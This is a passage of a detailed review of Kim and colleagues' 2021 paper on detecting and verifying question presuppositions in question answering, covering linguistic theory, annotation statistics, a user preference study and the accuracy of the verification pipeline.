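# "Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?": Kim and colleagues (2021) on verifying the presuppositions of questions

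## Presuppositions and why they matter for question answering

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that builds systems to answer questions in ordinary language. Some systems search the web, while others read a single document. Both kinds can fail by responding to a question without checking what it takes for granted. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied this failure in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, using the linguistic theory of presupposition to work out what such questions assume and what a better reply would look like.

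Kim and colleagues open with answers that two search engines gave them in January 2021. Google answered "Thomas Edison" when asked "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", and Bing answered "1896" when asked "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" Edison was not a linguist, and chemists had known about uranium since the eighteenth century, before Curie was born.

A different name or date would not have helped. A short answer gets most of its content from the question, so "Thomas Edison" means "the linguist who invented the lightbulb was Thomas Edison". Any other name would still imply that some linguist invented the lightbulb, and any year given in answer to the other question would imply that Curie discovered uranium. The cartoonist Randall Munroe had drawn attention to such answers in a 2020 tweet, "Learning new things from Google". Kim and colleagues thought these answers were so noticeable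 to users that they mattered more than their effect on benchmark scores would suggest.

### What a presupposition is

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. Someone who says "I love my hedgehog" presupposes that they have a hedgehog and asserts that they love it. Linguists call the word or construction that introduces a presupposition its trigger, which here is "my".

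Unlike the rest of a sentence's content, its presuppositions survive when the sentence is negated, turned into a question or qualified with "maybe". This is called projection, and it is the standard test for a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which implies that there is a knave, that somebody stole the tarts, and that the knave did something illegal. The negation, "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts", still implies the first two but not the third. The same is true of "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" and "Maybe it's the knave that stole the tarts".

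Projection has limits. A respondent can answer the question about the knave with "Certainly not: there is no knave here", which removes the presupposition without contradiction, whereas nobody can sensibly say "It's the knave that stole the tarts, but there is no knave." A corrective reply is therefore possible because a respondent can reject a presupposition that a hearer would otherwise infer from the question.

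The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel gave a more exact definition for questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* reports. A question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. So if every direct answer to a question entails a statement P, and P is false, then every direct answer is false too. No linguist invented the lightbulb, so "Edison", "Chomsky" and "Saussure" are all false answers to the lightbulb question.

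### Six triggers

Kim and colleagues started from lists of triggers in Stephen Levinson's textbook *Pragmatics* (1983) and a 1992 article by Rob van der Sandt, and kept the six kinds that appear often in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. They left out words like "too" and "again", which linguists have studied at length, because searchers seldom use them. The examples below are all real queries.

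| Trigger | Query | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Question word | who sings it's a hard knock life | Someone sings it |
| "The" | when is the year of the cat in chinese zodiac | The Chinese zodiac has a year of the cat, and only one |
| Factive verb | when was it discovered that the sun rotates | The sun rotates |
| Possessive 's | what do the colors on ecuador's flag mean | Ecuador has a flag |
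| Temporal clause or phrase | how old was macbeth when he died in the play | Macbeth dies in the play |
| Counterfactual | who would have been president if the south won the civil war | The South did not win the Civil War |

Using a factive verb, such as "discover", "find out" or "prove", normally commits the speaker to the truth of the clause that follows it. In the Curie example the trigger is "when" rather than "discover", because asking when something happened presupposes that it happened. A query often contains several triggers. The Ecuador query presupposes that there is a flag and, through "what", that its colours mean something. Most of these assumptions are harmless, but the one about the cat is false, since the cat belongs to the Vietnamese zodiac and the Chinese zodiac has a rabbit instead.

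### Where the theory is in dispute

Kim and colleagues follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in their treatment of "the". In 1905 Bertrand Russell had argued that "The King of France is bald" is false, because part of what it states is that France has a king. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence is neither true nor false, because it can have a truth value only if there is a king. On Russell's account, a system that answered "no" to "Is the King of France bald?" would be correct, if unhelpful, whereas on Strawson's account neither "yes" nor "no" is true. Kim and colleagues adopt a version with two parts, existence and uniqueness in context, so "I saw the cat" presupposes that there is a cat under discussion and that there is only one. They acknowledge that this is contested, and cite an analysis by Elizabeth Coppock and David Beaver on which "the" presupposes only a weaker form of uniqueness,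 and not existence.

Kim and colleagues also assume that presuppositions pass through a question with "who", "which" or "when" as they pass through negation, though they concede that projection in general is complicated. Verbs of saying and believing cause most of the difficulty. In 1973 the linguist Lauri Karttunen sorted embedding expressions into "holes", which let presuppositions through, "plugs", which block them, and "filters", which let only some through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a hole with "Perhaps the King of France is bald" and a plug with "Mary told Jim that the King of France was bald". On that classification, a searcher who asks why Mary told Jim this need not believe that France has a king, but a program that detected presuppositions only by the word "the" would still attribute that belief to the searcher.

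More fundamentally, the six triggers may not belong together. Kim and colleagues say that treating them all as presupposition is a simplification, and refer readers to Karttunen's *Presupposition* (2016), a retrospective on how linguists of Karttunen's own generation collected a "zoo" of triggers on the assumption that they were all the same kind of thing. In the slides for a talk that year, *Presuppositions*, Karttunen wrote more bluntly that the search for a single all-encompassing theory "has been a failure".

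Some measurements support this. Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *NOPE*, collected naturally occurring sentences with ten types of trigger, wrote a negated version of each, and asked people how likely the supposed presupposition was to be true given each version. The majority verdict stayed the same under negation 96% of the time for temporal clauses, but only 31% of the time for verbs that take a clause. The second figure is too low for factive verbs alone, because the researchers deliberately included verbs like "think" and "say" that few linguists would expect to presuppose anything. They also tested negation, not questions. Still, the results differ widely between triggers, and context matters even with "discover". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher warns a student that the Dean will hear of it if an assistant "discovers" that the student's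 work is "plagiarized". Stress on "discovers" suggests that the plagiarism is a fact, while stress on "plagiarized" leaves it open, but a typed query has no stress to distinguish the two readings.

The dispute most relevant to the 2021 paper is whether question words carry presuppositions, for example whether "Who came?" presupposes that someone came. If it does, "nobody" should be a rejection of the question, yet it seems a perfectly good answer. Richard (2026), in *Presuppositional and dynamic aspects of questions*, reviews sixty years of disagreement. One camp, starting with Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal in 1964, says that "someone came" is a presupposition. Another, which includes Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, treats it as closer to a conversational hint, which hearers infer from the fact that the speaker asked. Two observations favour the second camp. "Who cheated? Maybe nobody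 cheated" is coherent, whereas "Which student cheated? Maybe no student cheated" is odd. And if Bill and Mary both think that no one came to the party, we can fairly say they agree on who came, which makes sense only if "no one" is among the answers.

Richard proposes that "who" has two readings. Suppose John finds a sock in the cellar and asks the family who went down there yesterday. He has a particular person in mind, the owner of the sock, so "nobody" would sound like a lie. If he smells gas instead and wants to know whether anyone noticed it a day earlier, he can ask the same question in the same words, but now "nobody" is useful information.

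This argument applies to plain "who" and "what" questions, which are common among search queries, but not to the title question, because linguists consistently treat "which" with a singular noun as presupposing existence.

### Words or speakers

Several of these disputes stem from a disagreement about whether words or people presuppose things. On the semantic view, which descends from Gottlob Frege and Strawson, presuppositions come with the meanings of particular words. On Robert Stalnaker's pragmatic view, people presuppose things, and a sentence's presuppositions are just what a speaker uttering it would normally expect everyone in the conversation to accept already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of the pragmatic view with two uses of "know". We conclude from "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive" that Luke was alive. But when an American general told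 reporters "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", nobody concluded that Mullah Omar was alive, because a speaker who took that for granted wouldn't have said he didn't know it. The verb is the same, and the difference comes from reasoning about the speaker. Roberts and Simons (2023) continue the pragmatic tradition in *Preconditions and Projection*, arguing that factive verbs have no presuppositions built into their meaning.

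A list of triggers fits the semantic view best and is easiest for a program to use, but some assumptions have no trigger. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) therefore take the pragmatic view in *CREPE*, a dataset of questions from Reddit. One user asks how any action can happen if everything has an equal and opposite reaction. The user mistakenly assumes that both forces act on the same object, but no single word in the question introduces that assumption.

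### An older idea: correcting the questioner

Computer scientists had encountered the practical problem long before. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, Kaplan (1978) discussed programs that let people query a database in English. Kaplan called a question "loaded" if the questioner presumes something false, and gave an example exchange with a typical system. The user asks which students got an F in course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system answers "None." The user then asks whether anyone failed it ("No"), how many people passed ("Zero"), and whether the course was given that spring ("No"). All four answers are correct, but Kaplan called it "stonewalling" to leave the user's mistake in place, as the first three do.

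The remedy is a "corrective indirect response", which denies the false assumption instead of answering the question. If someone asks which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners, and no department sells knives, "None" is true. But "No departments sell knives" is better, because a bare "None" would tacitly confirm that some departments do. Kaplan based his argument on the convention that, in cooperative conversation, a questioner should leave the respondent a choice of direct answers. Someone who believed the presupposition was false would leave no such choice, so the respondent can infer that the questioner does not believe it is false.

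Kaplan also built a system, CO-OP, that worked this way. It turned a query such as "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" into a small graph whose nodes were sets (students, Fs, courses, Linguistics) and whose links were the relations between them. Each connected piece of the graph corresponded to an assumption that the matching set was not empty. When a query returned nothing, CO-OP ran the pieces as separate queries and reported the smallest one that failed, for instance "I don't know of any linguistics courses". It needed only the wording of the question and the database, not special knowledge of the subject. It did not require uniqueness. When a query asked for "the contact" at NASA headquarters, which had several, CO-OP listed them all. Kim and colleagues suggest the same treatment as future work.

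Kaplan's paper distinguishes a presupposition, which every direct answer entails, from a "presumption", which every direct answer but one may entail. This distinction also offers a way to handle "Who came?". If "nobody" is a proper answer, then "someone came" is a presumption. "Nobody came" would then both correct the questioner and answer the question, so it would be wrong to call the question unanswerable.

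The 2021 paper does not cite Kaplan, but it takes much the same approach of finding the assumption, checking it, and denying it if it fails. The main difference is the source the checker has to consult. If a course is missing from a university's own records, it probably did not run, but a fact missing from one Wikipedia page may still be true.

### Question answering in 2021

Many systems of the time were extractive, meaning that they copied their answers word for word from a document. A standard test for them was Natural Questions, released by Google in 2019, which pairs each search query with a Wikipedia page. Human annotators marked the passage that answered the query if they could find one. They found none for 51% of the questions, and the correct output for those was the label "Unanswerable". Kim and colleagues trace about a fifth of these cases to presuppositions. For "Who is the current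 monarch of France?", they note, the label is correct, but "There is no current monarch of France" would be more informative. They call systems that may consult only the one document "closed-book", although the term elsewhere generally means answering from a model's memory with no document. Open-domain systems, which search a large collection, often had no "Unanswerable" label, so they answered questions like "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with a name.

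## Failed presuppositions as an explanation of unanswerable questions

Natural Questions includes the query "what is the stock symbol for mars candy". Mars is not publicly traded, so it has no stock symbol, and a system cannot answer the query by copying text from a Wikipedia page. The page probably doesn't mention the lack of a symbol either, because writers seldom record what does not exist. As with the query about the monarch of France, "Unanswerable" is the correct label, but "There is no stock symbol for Mars candy" would be more informative.

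The argument from examples like this has three premises. The first is that many unanswerable questions contain a presupposition that the source does not support. The second is that denying the presupposition explains why the question has no answer, and the third is that users prefer this explanation to being told only that the question is unanswerable. Kim and colleagues support the first premise with a count and the third with a small experiment, but the second rests mostly on reasoning.

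### How many unanswerable questions contain one

Two of the authors read 100 unanswerable wh-questions (those with "who", "what", "when" and so on), drawn at random from the dataset's development set. They used only questions for which all five annotators had found no answer. For each one, they decided whether an unverifiable presupposition (one that the linked Wikipedia page neither states nor implies) could explain the missing answer. If not, they gave another reason.

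The two annotators agreed on presupposition failure for 30 of the 100 questions. Their overall agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.586, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that they disagreed about roughly 20 questions, so 30% is a strict count, and including the questions that only one of them marked could have brought it close to 50%. A sample of 100 also leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

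| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable presupposition | 30% | what is the stock symbol for mars candy |
| Unclear reference | 9% | what kind of vw jetta do i have |
| Wrong page retrieved | 6% | when did the salvation army come to australia (the page was about Safe Schools Coalition Australia) |
| Subjective question | 3% | what is the perfect height for a model |
| Presupposition is common sense, but not on the page | 3% | where does how to make an american quilt take place |
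| Answerable after all | 8% | when do other cultures celebrate the new year |
| Malformed, or not a question | 3% | where do you go my lovely full version |

The shares add up to only 62% because Kim and colleagues list example causes, and only where both annotators agreed.

According to the paper, unclear references, wrong pages, subjective questions and common-sense presuppositions together account for another 21% of the unanswerable questions. For these, pointing to a presupposition would be only partly informative. A system could tell the Jetta owner that it cannot verify that they have a Jetta, but the main problem is that it can't identify who "I" refers to. For the question about the quilt film, the reply would cast doubt on whether the story takes place anywhere.

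The paper's headline figure is also 21%, but it comes from a different calculation. Wh-questions make up about 69% of the development set, and 30% of 69% is about 21%. This assumes that wh-questions are as common among the unanswerable questions as in the whole set, and it counts no failed presuppositions among other queries, such as yes/no questions and strings of keywords. Yes/no questions can also have failed presuppositions, as "Is the King of France bald?" does, so the headline figure may be somewhat too low.

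The 21% is a share of unanswerable questions only. Since 51% of Natural Questions is unanswerable, the share of all its questions is roughly 11%. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) quotes the 21% as the rate among natural questions in general, which is about twice what the 2021 analysis supports.

### Unverifiable is not the same as false

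A second analysis of the same dataset gave a very different result. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, classified 450 unanswerable questions, again choosing ones that annotators had unanimously found to have no answer. They attributed only 3% to a false premise. Their example is "what harry potter movie came out in 2008". No Harry Potter film came out in 2008, because the studio had postponed the sixth film from that year to 2009.

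Part of the gap comes from the samples. Asai and Choi included queries of every form, and judged 38% of them invalid because they were too vague, ambiguous or subjective to have a single answer. One of these was just "the judds love can build a bridge album". Kim and colleagues excluded most such fragments by using only wh-questions. The fairer comparison is between 21% and 3%, which is still a sevenfold difference.

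Most of the remaining difference probably comes from where the researchers looked. Kim and colleagues consulted only the linked page, while Asai and Choi searched the web. Asai and Choi classified 25% of the questions as failures to retrieve a page with the answer, including "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd". The linked page was about the right season of the television series, but the answer, September 11, 2018, was elsewhere. The question correctly presupposes that the season came out on DVD. If the linked page does not mention a DVD release, however, the presupposition is unverifiable, and Kim and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. Asai and Choi found about three quarters of the answers to such factual questions outside Wikipedia, and about a fifth in a different Wikipedia article.

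Other questions have answers, and the person asking has made no mistake, but the rules of the task let annotators mark them unanswerable. Annotators could do this if the answer was spread over several paragraphs, as it might be for "how many states in india have at least one international border". Asai and Choi classify 6% of the questions in their sample as needing several pieces of evidence like this, and another 20% as needing a longer explanation than any one paragraph gives.

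The Mars and DVD presuppositions are both unverifiable, but only the Mars one is false. Kim and colleagues call both kinds "failed" and introduce the problem with plainly false presuppositions, about the lightbulb and uranium, but they counted unverifiable ones. Their analysis is good evidence that a single Wikipedia page often fails to support what a question assumes, but not that a fifth of unanswerable queries come from people who are mistaken. By Asai and Choi's count, false premises account for about 1.5% of all Natural Questions.

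### How common false presuppositions are

Other researchers have since looked for false presuppositions in several kinds of question. Yu and colleagues, who made the CREPE dataset, examined questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and a small sample that specialists had asked about research papers in natural language processing. Wang and colleagues took questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Srikanth, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Pregnant Questions*, had health experts write down what 500 questions about pregnancy and infant care assumed or implied, and had other experts judge whether each item was true.

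| Source of the estimate | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Unanswerable wh-questions in Natural Questions | Presupposition unverifiable from one page | 30% |
| Asai and Choi | Unanswerable questions in Natural Questions | False premise, after a web search | 3% |
| Yu and colleagues | All of Natural Questions | False presupposition | Under 5% |
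| Yu and colleagues | Reddit questions | False presupposition that the top reply points out | 25% |
| Yu and colleagues | 48 unanswerable questions about research papers | False presupposition | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 questions to ChatGPT | False presupposition | 13% |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Individual assumptions and implications, not questions | False or subjective | 20.1% (Natural Questions), 30.8% (Reddit), 22.5% (a health app) |

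These figures measure different things and should not be ranked against each other. Yu and colleagues suspect that Google's heavy filtering of queries removed many false presuppositions from Natural Questions, which may partly explain its low figure. The Reddit forum, by contrast, attracts people who are already puzzled, often because they have misunderstood something.

The Reddit figure also depends on what counts as a rejection. Annotators read each question alongside its most upvoted reply and recorded a false presupposition if the reply identified one. Yu and colleagues note that another team found only 10% on the same forum because it did not count replies that partly rejected the premise. It can also be unclear whether the asker presupposed anything false. One user asked how executives can sit on the boards of several Fortune 500 companies. The top reply explained that boards meet only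 occasionally and leave daily business to the chief executive, but the user may not have thought otherwise.

Wang and colleagues discarded questions they could not judge, for instance because the subject needed expertise. That probably lowers their figure of 13%, since people are more likely to be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, and Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine and law. The figure is also a rough estimate, because their second annotators disagreed with the first on 15% of the questions, slightly more than the share counted as having false presuppositions.

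The maternal-health figures count assumptions and implications rather than questions. Each question gave rise to between four and six of these on average, so the share of questions with at least one doubtful item could be much higher than the share of doubtful items. Srikanth and colleagues also selected Reddit questions partly by looking for replies that corrected an assumption, which raises the figure for that source. They found that false beliefs appeared more often as implicatures, which a question suggests without taking for granted, than as presuppositions, so a count of presuppositions alone would miss the false implicatures. Srikanth and colleagues describe the questions in the 2021 paper as unanswerable "due to false presuppositions", although that paper measured whether presuppositions could be verified.

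False presuppositions seem to be rare in Natural Questions but common enough elsewhere to matter. They occur in perhaps one in eight questions in ordinary chatbot use, and more often when people ask about things that confuse them. The case for handling them is therefore stronger outside the dataset that Kim and colleagues studied.

### When a denial explains something

Denying a presupposition explains the lack of an answer because every direct answer entails what the question presupposes. Any page that gave a stock symbol for Mars would show that Mars has one, so a page that gives no support for the existence of a symbol cannot contain the answer. This holds whether the presupposition is false or merely missing from the page.

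This explanation can also be nearly circular. Of the 30 failed presuppositions that Kim and colleagues found, 19 came from question words, 10 from "the" and one from a factive verb. A question word presupposes roughly that the question has an answer. When a system reports that it could not verify this, the user may learn little more than that the system found no answer.

The two statements are not quite equivalent. A page about a company might mention that its shares trade in New York but leave out the symbol. The page would support the presupposition of "what is the stock symbol" without answering the question. A system that checked the presupposition could distinguish this company, whose symbol the user can look up elsewhere, from Mars, whose page gives no sign that a symbol exists.

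How useful the distinction is depends on what the page could be expected to include. Consider two queries whose presuppositions both come from question words:

- "when does back to the future part 4 come out". Kim and colleagues suggest replying that the system could not verify that the film will ever come out. This is informative, because an article about the film series would very likely mention a fourth film if a studio had announced one.
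- "where can i buy a japanese dwarf flying squirrel". Their reply is that the system "could not verify that you can buy a Japanese Dwarf Flying Squirrel anywhere". This adds much less, because an encyclopedia article about an animal would not normally list places that sell it. A user might wrongly conclude that nobody does.

The Mars question is like the one about the film, since an article about a large company would usually mention a stock listing. The DVD question is more like the one about the squirrel, because an article about a television season can easily leave out the DVD release.

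Kim and colleagues were aware of the risk. Their system's explanations use the words "we could not verify that" or "it is unclear that" instead of calling the presupposition false, because evidence missing from one document may be in another. This makes the replies more accurate but also weaker. The Mars example is persuasive because of the reply "There is no stock symbol for Mars candy", from which the user learns to stop looking. The system would say only that it could not verify that a symbol exists, and it would reply the same way about the DVD, even though the user should keep looking in that case.

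A denial fully explains the missing answer when the presupposition is false and the system has evidence that it is. If the system has only failed to verify the presupposition, the reply explains why this page did not help, and its usefulness depends on how complete the page is.

### Whether people prefer the explanation

To test the claim about users, Kim and colleagues assembled 100 unanswerable questions for which two of the authors had independently and confidently identified a presupposition failure. This was a separate set from the random sample behind the 30% figure. Each question came with four possible answers, and for the squirrel query they were as follows:

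- **A bare label.** "This question is unanswerable." This is the best that existing systems with an "Unanswerable" option could do.
- **A presupposition-based explanation.** The question is unanswerable because the system could not verify that anyone can buy the squirrel anywhere.
- **A random explanation.** The question is unanswerable "because" the squirrel grows to 20 cm and has a membrane that lets it glide between trees. Kim and colleagues took a random sentence from a Wikipedia article on the topic, to check that people did not simply prefer longer answers.
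- **An open-domain answer.** This came from Dense Passage Retrieval, a system that searched all of Wikipedia, and was a sentence about an owner who had decided not to sell something on eBay again. Its purpose was to test whether a larger source would make the problem disappear. The authors tidied the sentences so that people would not mark them down for bad grammar.

Kim and colleagues recruited five people on an internal Google crowdsourcing platform to compare the four answers to each question in all six possible pairs, which came to 600 comparisons per person. The raters imagined they had typed the question into two systems, then chose the answer they preferred or marked both as good or both as bad. The researchers randomized the order of the comparisons and the side on which each answer appeared. They also used a nonsensical example in the instructions, about whether potatoes are fruit,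 to avoid hinting at a preferred style.

The raters preferred the presupposition-based explanation to each of the other three answers, especially the bare label. This supports the claim that people like to be told what is wrong with a question, at least when the explanation is well written and relevant.

This result does not show that the raters would have liked the system's actual output. Kim and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, in more fluent English than the program's templates produced, and chose questions where they were confident the explanation applied. That was a sensible way to test whether the goal was worth pursuing before building the system, but in ordinary use some explanations would identify the wrong presupposition or question a true one. The 3,000 judgments also came from only five raters, so they are not independent, and the paper does not report how far the raters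 agreed.

The control for length is also weak. A squirrel's ability to glide has nothing to do with where to buy one, so raters could have rejected that answer because it made no sense. A better control would have been equally long but sensible. For the Mars query, it might have been "This question is unanswerable because the article we consulted has no information about the stock market." If raters still preferred the sentence about the missing stock symbol, that would be evidence for presuppositions in particular. Without such a control, raters may have preferred the presupposition explanations only because they gave a relevant reason.

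The comparison with the open-domain system was also uneven, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because it compared a real system's output with ideal answers, although the real system could draw on all of Wikipedia. One competitive system of the time did not solve the problem by searching more widely. A better search might have found that Mars is a private company, which would have been a more useful reply than any of the four.

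Later work gives some independent support for correcting mistaken assumptions. Srikanth and colleagues found that health experts who answered questions without being told to look for assumptions were more likely to address an inference when it was false. When the researchers gave a question-answering system a list of such inferences, expert raters found its answers to questions with at least one plausible false inference more helpful and informative. In that setting, however, the system could tell parents what was wrong and what to do instead. Telling them that newborns need breast milk or formula, not a non-dairy substitute, is far more useful than telling them that the substitute's safety could not be verified.

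Preference is also only one measure of a good answer, and Kim and colleagues mention trustworthiness as another. The raters did not need to know whether the squirrel was for sale. Someone who wanted the *This Is Us* DVD might be satisfied with a fluent explanation that no release could be verified, and so miss a DVD that was in the shops.

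## How the verification pipeline works and how well it did

People wrote the explanations that the raters preferred. To write such explanations, a program must work out what a question presupposes, check each presupposition against a source, and tell the user which one failed. Kim and colleagues built a component for each step, using hand-written rules for the first and third and neural networks for the second. Newer methods often prompt a large language model to do these steps, as Wang and colleagues describe.

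### One question through the three steps

The query "when does back to the future part 4 come out" presupposes that a fourth film is on the way. Lussier (2026) notes in *'Back to the Future' Is Perfect* that the original has had only two sequels.

The generator recognises "when" as a trigger and completes the template "there is some point in time that" with the rest of the query, rearranged as the statement "back to the future part 4 comes out". The verifier compares the result with the Wikipedia page linked to the query. If it finds no support, it labels the presupposition "not verifiable". The last step then puts the fixed opening "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that" in front of the presupposition. The reply is clumsy, but the user can learn from it that the film may not be coming.

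### Turning a question into presuppositions

The generator works from a parse tree, a diagram that groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. For each trigger it finds, it moves or copies part of the tree into a template. "Which philosopher" becomes "some philosopher", and for a factive verb such as "discovered", the generator copies the clause that follows. Some triggers produce two presuppositions. The question "why did jean valjean take care of cosette" produces the presuppositions that he took care of her and that there is some reason he did. The word "the" produces the presuppositions that the thing exists and that it is "contextually unique".

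One of the authors checked 162 presuppositions the generator produced from 53 questions, a sample with at least ten examples of each category. Of these, 134 (82.7%) were valid, 18 were ungrammatical, and 10 were grammatical but not something the question presupposed.

Most of the last group came from rules that ignore meaning. The possessive template turns "Elsa's sister" into "'Elsa' has 'sister'", which is awkward but correct, but it also wrongly turns "Bachelor's degree" into "'Bachelor' has 'degree'".

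Another error came from the query "who does pip believe is estella's mother", about two characters in *Great Expectations*. The generator produced "'estella' has 'mother'", although verbs of believing, like verbs of saying, may block presuppositions. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Presupposition* point out that hearers often take such a presupposition to be true unless they already know otherwise. The output was harmless here because Estella does have a mother in the novel.

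The 82.7% figure covers only the presuppositions the generator produced, not any it missed. It is also a rate per presupposition, and the average question had three. If errors were independent, only about 57% of questions with three presuppositions would be error-free. The actual share may be higher, because a bad parse probably spoils several presuppositions of the same question.

### Four ways to check a presupposition

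To test verification separately, Kim and colleagues corrected the generator's output by hand and removed anything the questions did not presuppose. Two of them then labelled 462 presuppositions as verifiable or not verifiable from the linked Wikipedia page. Their agreement was moderately good, with a kappa of 0.658, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They used 234 presuppositions for development and 228 for testing, and kept each question's presuppositions in the same set.

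The simplest verifier used natural language inference (NLI) to check whether a Wikipedia page entailed the presupposition. Pages were often too long for the NLI model, ALBERT, so the researchers ran it on each sentence separately. Splitting the text can help even when it would fit. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes an NLI model that gave a 91% probability that a document entailed a summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. The same model detected the unsupported sentence when it compared the texts sentence by sentence.

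Kim and colleagues first used ALBERT "zero-shot", without training it on any presuppositions. They compared a version trained on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, with one trained on QNLI. In QNLI, as *ConvBERT* (2020) explains, a model classifies whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The QNLI version was right 73% of the time and the MNLI version only 51%, even though QNLI seems a poorer match, since presuppositions are statements.

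Kim and colleagues suggest that QNLI helped because it also comes from Wikipedia. The way its examples were chosen may have helped too. According to *GLUE* (2018), which introduced the benchmark that includes QNLI, the dataset's creators favoured questions that closely resembled a sentence without the answer. Training on such examples should teach a model not to rely on shared words alone. That should help with an article about *Back to the Future*, where many sentences share words with the presupposition about Part 4.

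For the second strategy, Kim and colleagues trained the QNLI model further on presuppositions, because ordinary NLI data contains nothing like "is contextually unique". They paired the presuppositions of 1,000 questions with sentences from the linked pages, giving 15,929 pairs. Three raters judged whether each sentence supported the presupposition, and the majority decided. The extra training improved the verifier a little. However, the sentences were picked at random, so many were probably irrelevant, and the training data may have included few of the near misses that make the task hard.

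The third strategy used KGAT, a fact-checking model from *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019). KGAT was trained on FEVER, a collection of 185,455 claims, each labelled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information. The model links the evidence sentences in a graph and passes information between them before classifying the claim, so it can combine facts from different sentences. Kim and colleagues hoped that this would help with uniqueness. A verifier may have to consider the whole page to establish that the Chinese zodiac has only one year of the cat.

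KGAT did no better than the QNLI model. One possible reason is that it uses only a few sentences selected by a search step, five per claim in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Although five sentences can show that something exists, they seldom show that it is unique.

The last strategy applied the presupposition generator to the Wikipedia page as well as the question. For example, a sentence that mentions "Ecuador's flag" presupposes that Ecuador has a flag, and the generator can turn that into a separate statement. The QNLI model then compared the two sets of statements, since word-for-word matching would have failed because Wikipedia tends to use longer descriptions than searchers do. This hybrid did best when it also used the original sentences and the extra training.

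| Verifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common label | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| NLI, trained on MNLI | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| NLI, trained on QNLI | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Fact-checking model (KGAT) | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| QNLI model with extra training | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Hybrid, using sentences and their presuppositions | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Hybrid with extra training | 0.79 | 0.60 |

### What the scores mean

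The best verifier was only one percentage point more accurate than a program that gives the same label every time, a difference of about two of the 228 test presuppositions.

Kim and colleagues put more weight on macro F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores, which penalises a verifier for ignoring the rarer label. Suppose 78 of 100 presuppositions have the common label and a program gives that label to all 100. It finds all 78, so its recall for that label is 1, and 78% of its guesses are right, so its precision is 0.78. The F1 score for the common label is 2 × 0.78 × 1 / (0.78 + 1), or about 0.88. The program never finds the rarer label, so its F1 score for that label is 0 and its macro F1 is about 0.44.

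The rise from 0.44 to 0.60, which Kim and colleagues call substantial, is measured against a baseline that is easy to beat. A program that guessed at random, giving the common label 78% of the time, would score about 0.50 without reading the page, and the MNLI model did no better than that.

The paper does not report which label was rarer, but it was presumably "not verifiable", since a question usually has several presuppositions and most are harmless. If so, the published scores imply that the best verifier caught only a fifth to a quarter of the unverifiable presuppositions, which the system was meant to find.

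### When one supporting sentence is enough

The way the NLI verifiers combined their results may be part of the difficulty. They counted a presupposition as verifiable if at least *k* sentences supported it, and Kim and colleagues set *k* to 1. As they point out, this would be correct for a perfect verifier, because a page needs to state a fact only once. But the more sentences an imperfect verifier checks, the more likely it is to find support by mistake.

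Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model wrongly sees support in 1% of irrelevant sentences, and a page has 100 sentences, none of which support the presupposition. If the errors are independent, the chance of making none on the whole page is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The verifier would therefore wrongly verify about 63% of unsupported presuppositions. Requiring two supporting sentences would cut this to about 26%, but the verifier would then miss any fact that the page states only once.

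A hundred sentences is not unusually long for a Natural Questions example. Ainslie, Ontañón and colleagues (2020), in *ETC*, give the median length as about 4,000 word pieces (words or parts of words), or roughly 130 sentences at 30 pieces each. The 63% figure assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misreads one sentence about a film is likely to misread similar ones. The same number of mistakes would then fall on fewer presuppositions, so the true rate would be lower.

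Other researchers ran into the same weakness and tried to fix it. Laban and colleagues warn that a score based only on the best-supporting sentence is "highly sensitive to extrema", and they trained a small additional layer to use the scores of all the sentences instead. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, take the sentences that most strongly support a claim and those that most strongly contradict it, and run the model again on all of them together. The model can then use evidence from both sides and combine information from a few sentences.

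### Why the reply says "could not verify"

The program opened with either "we could not verify that" or "it is unclear that", depending on the type of presupposition. Neither phrase means that the presupposition is false, since another document might support it. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that a page will occasionally refute a presupposition outright, but thought this was rare.

The system could not have given the stronger reply in those rare cases, because the verification labels do not distinguish a page that rules out a fourth film from a page that never mentions one. FEVER separates refuted claims from claims with too little evidence, but the best verifiers relied on QNLI, which labels only whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

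Kim and colleagues did not measure the quality of the templated replies, or how often the three steps together picked out the right presupposition.

### Adding presuppositions to a question-answering model

In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues gave the presuppositions and their labels to an existing system, rather than using them to explain why a question had no answer. They hoped the system would answer more questions correctly and recognise more of the unanswerable ones.

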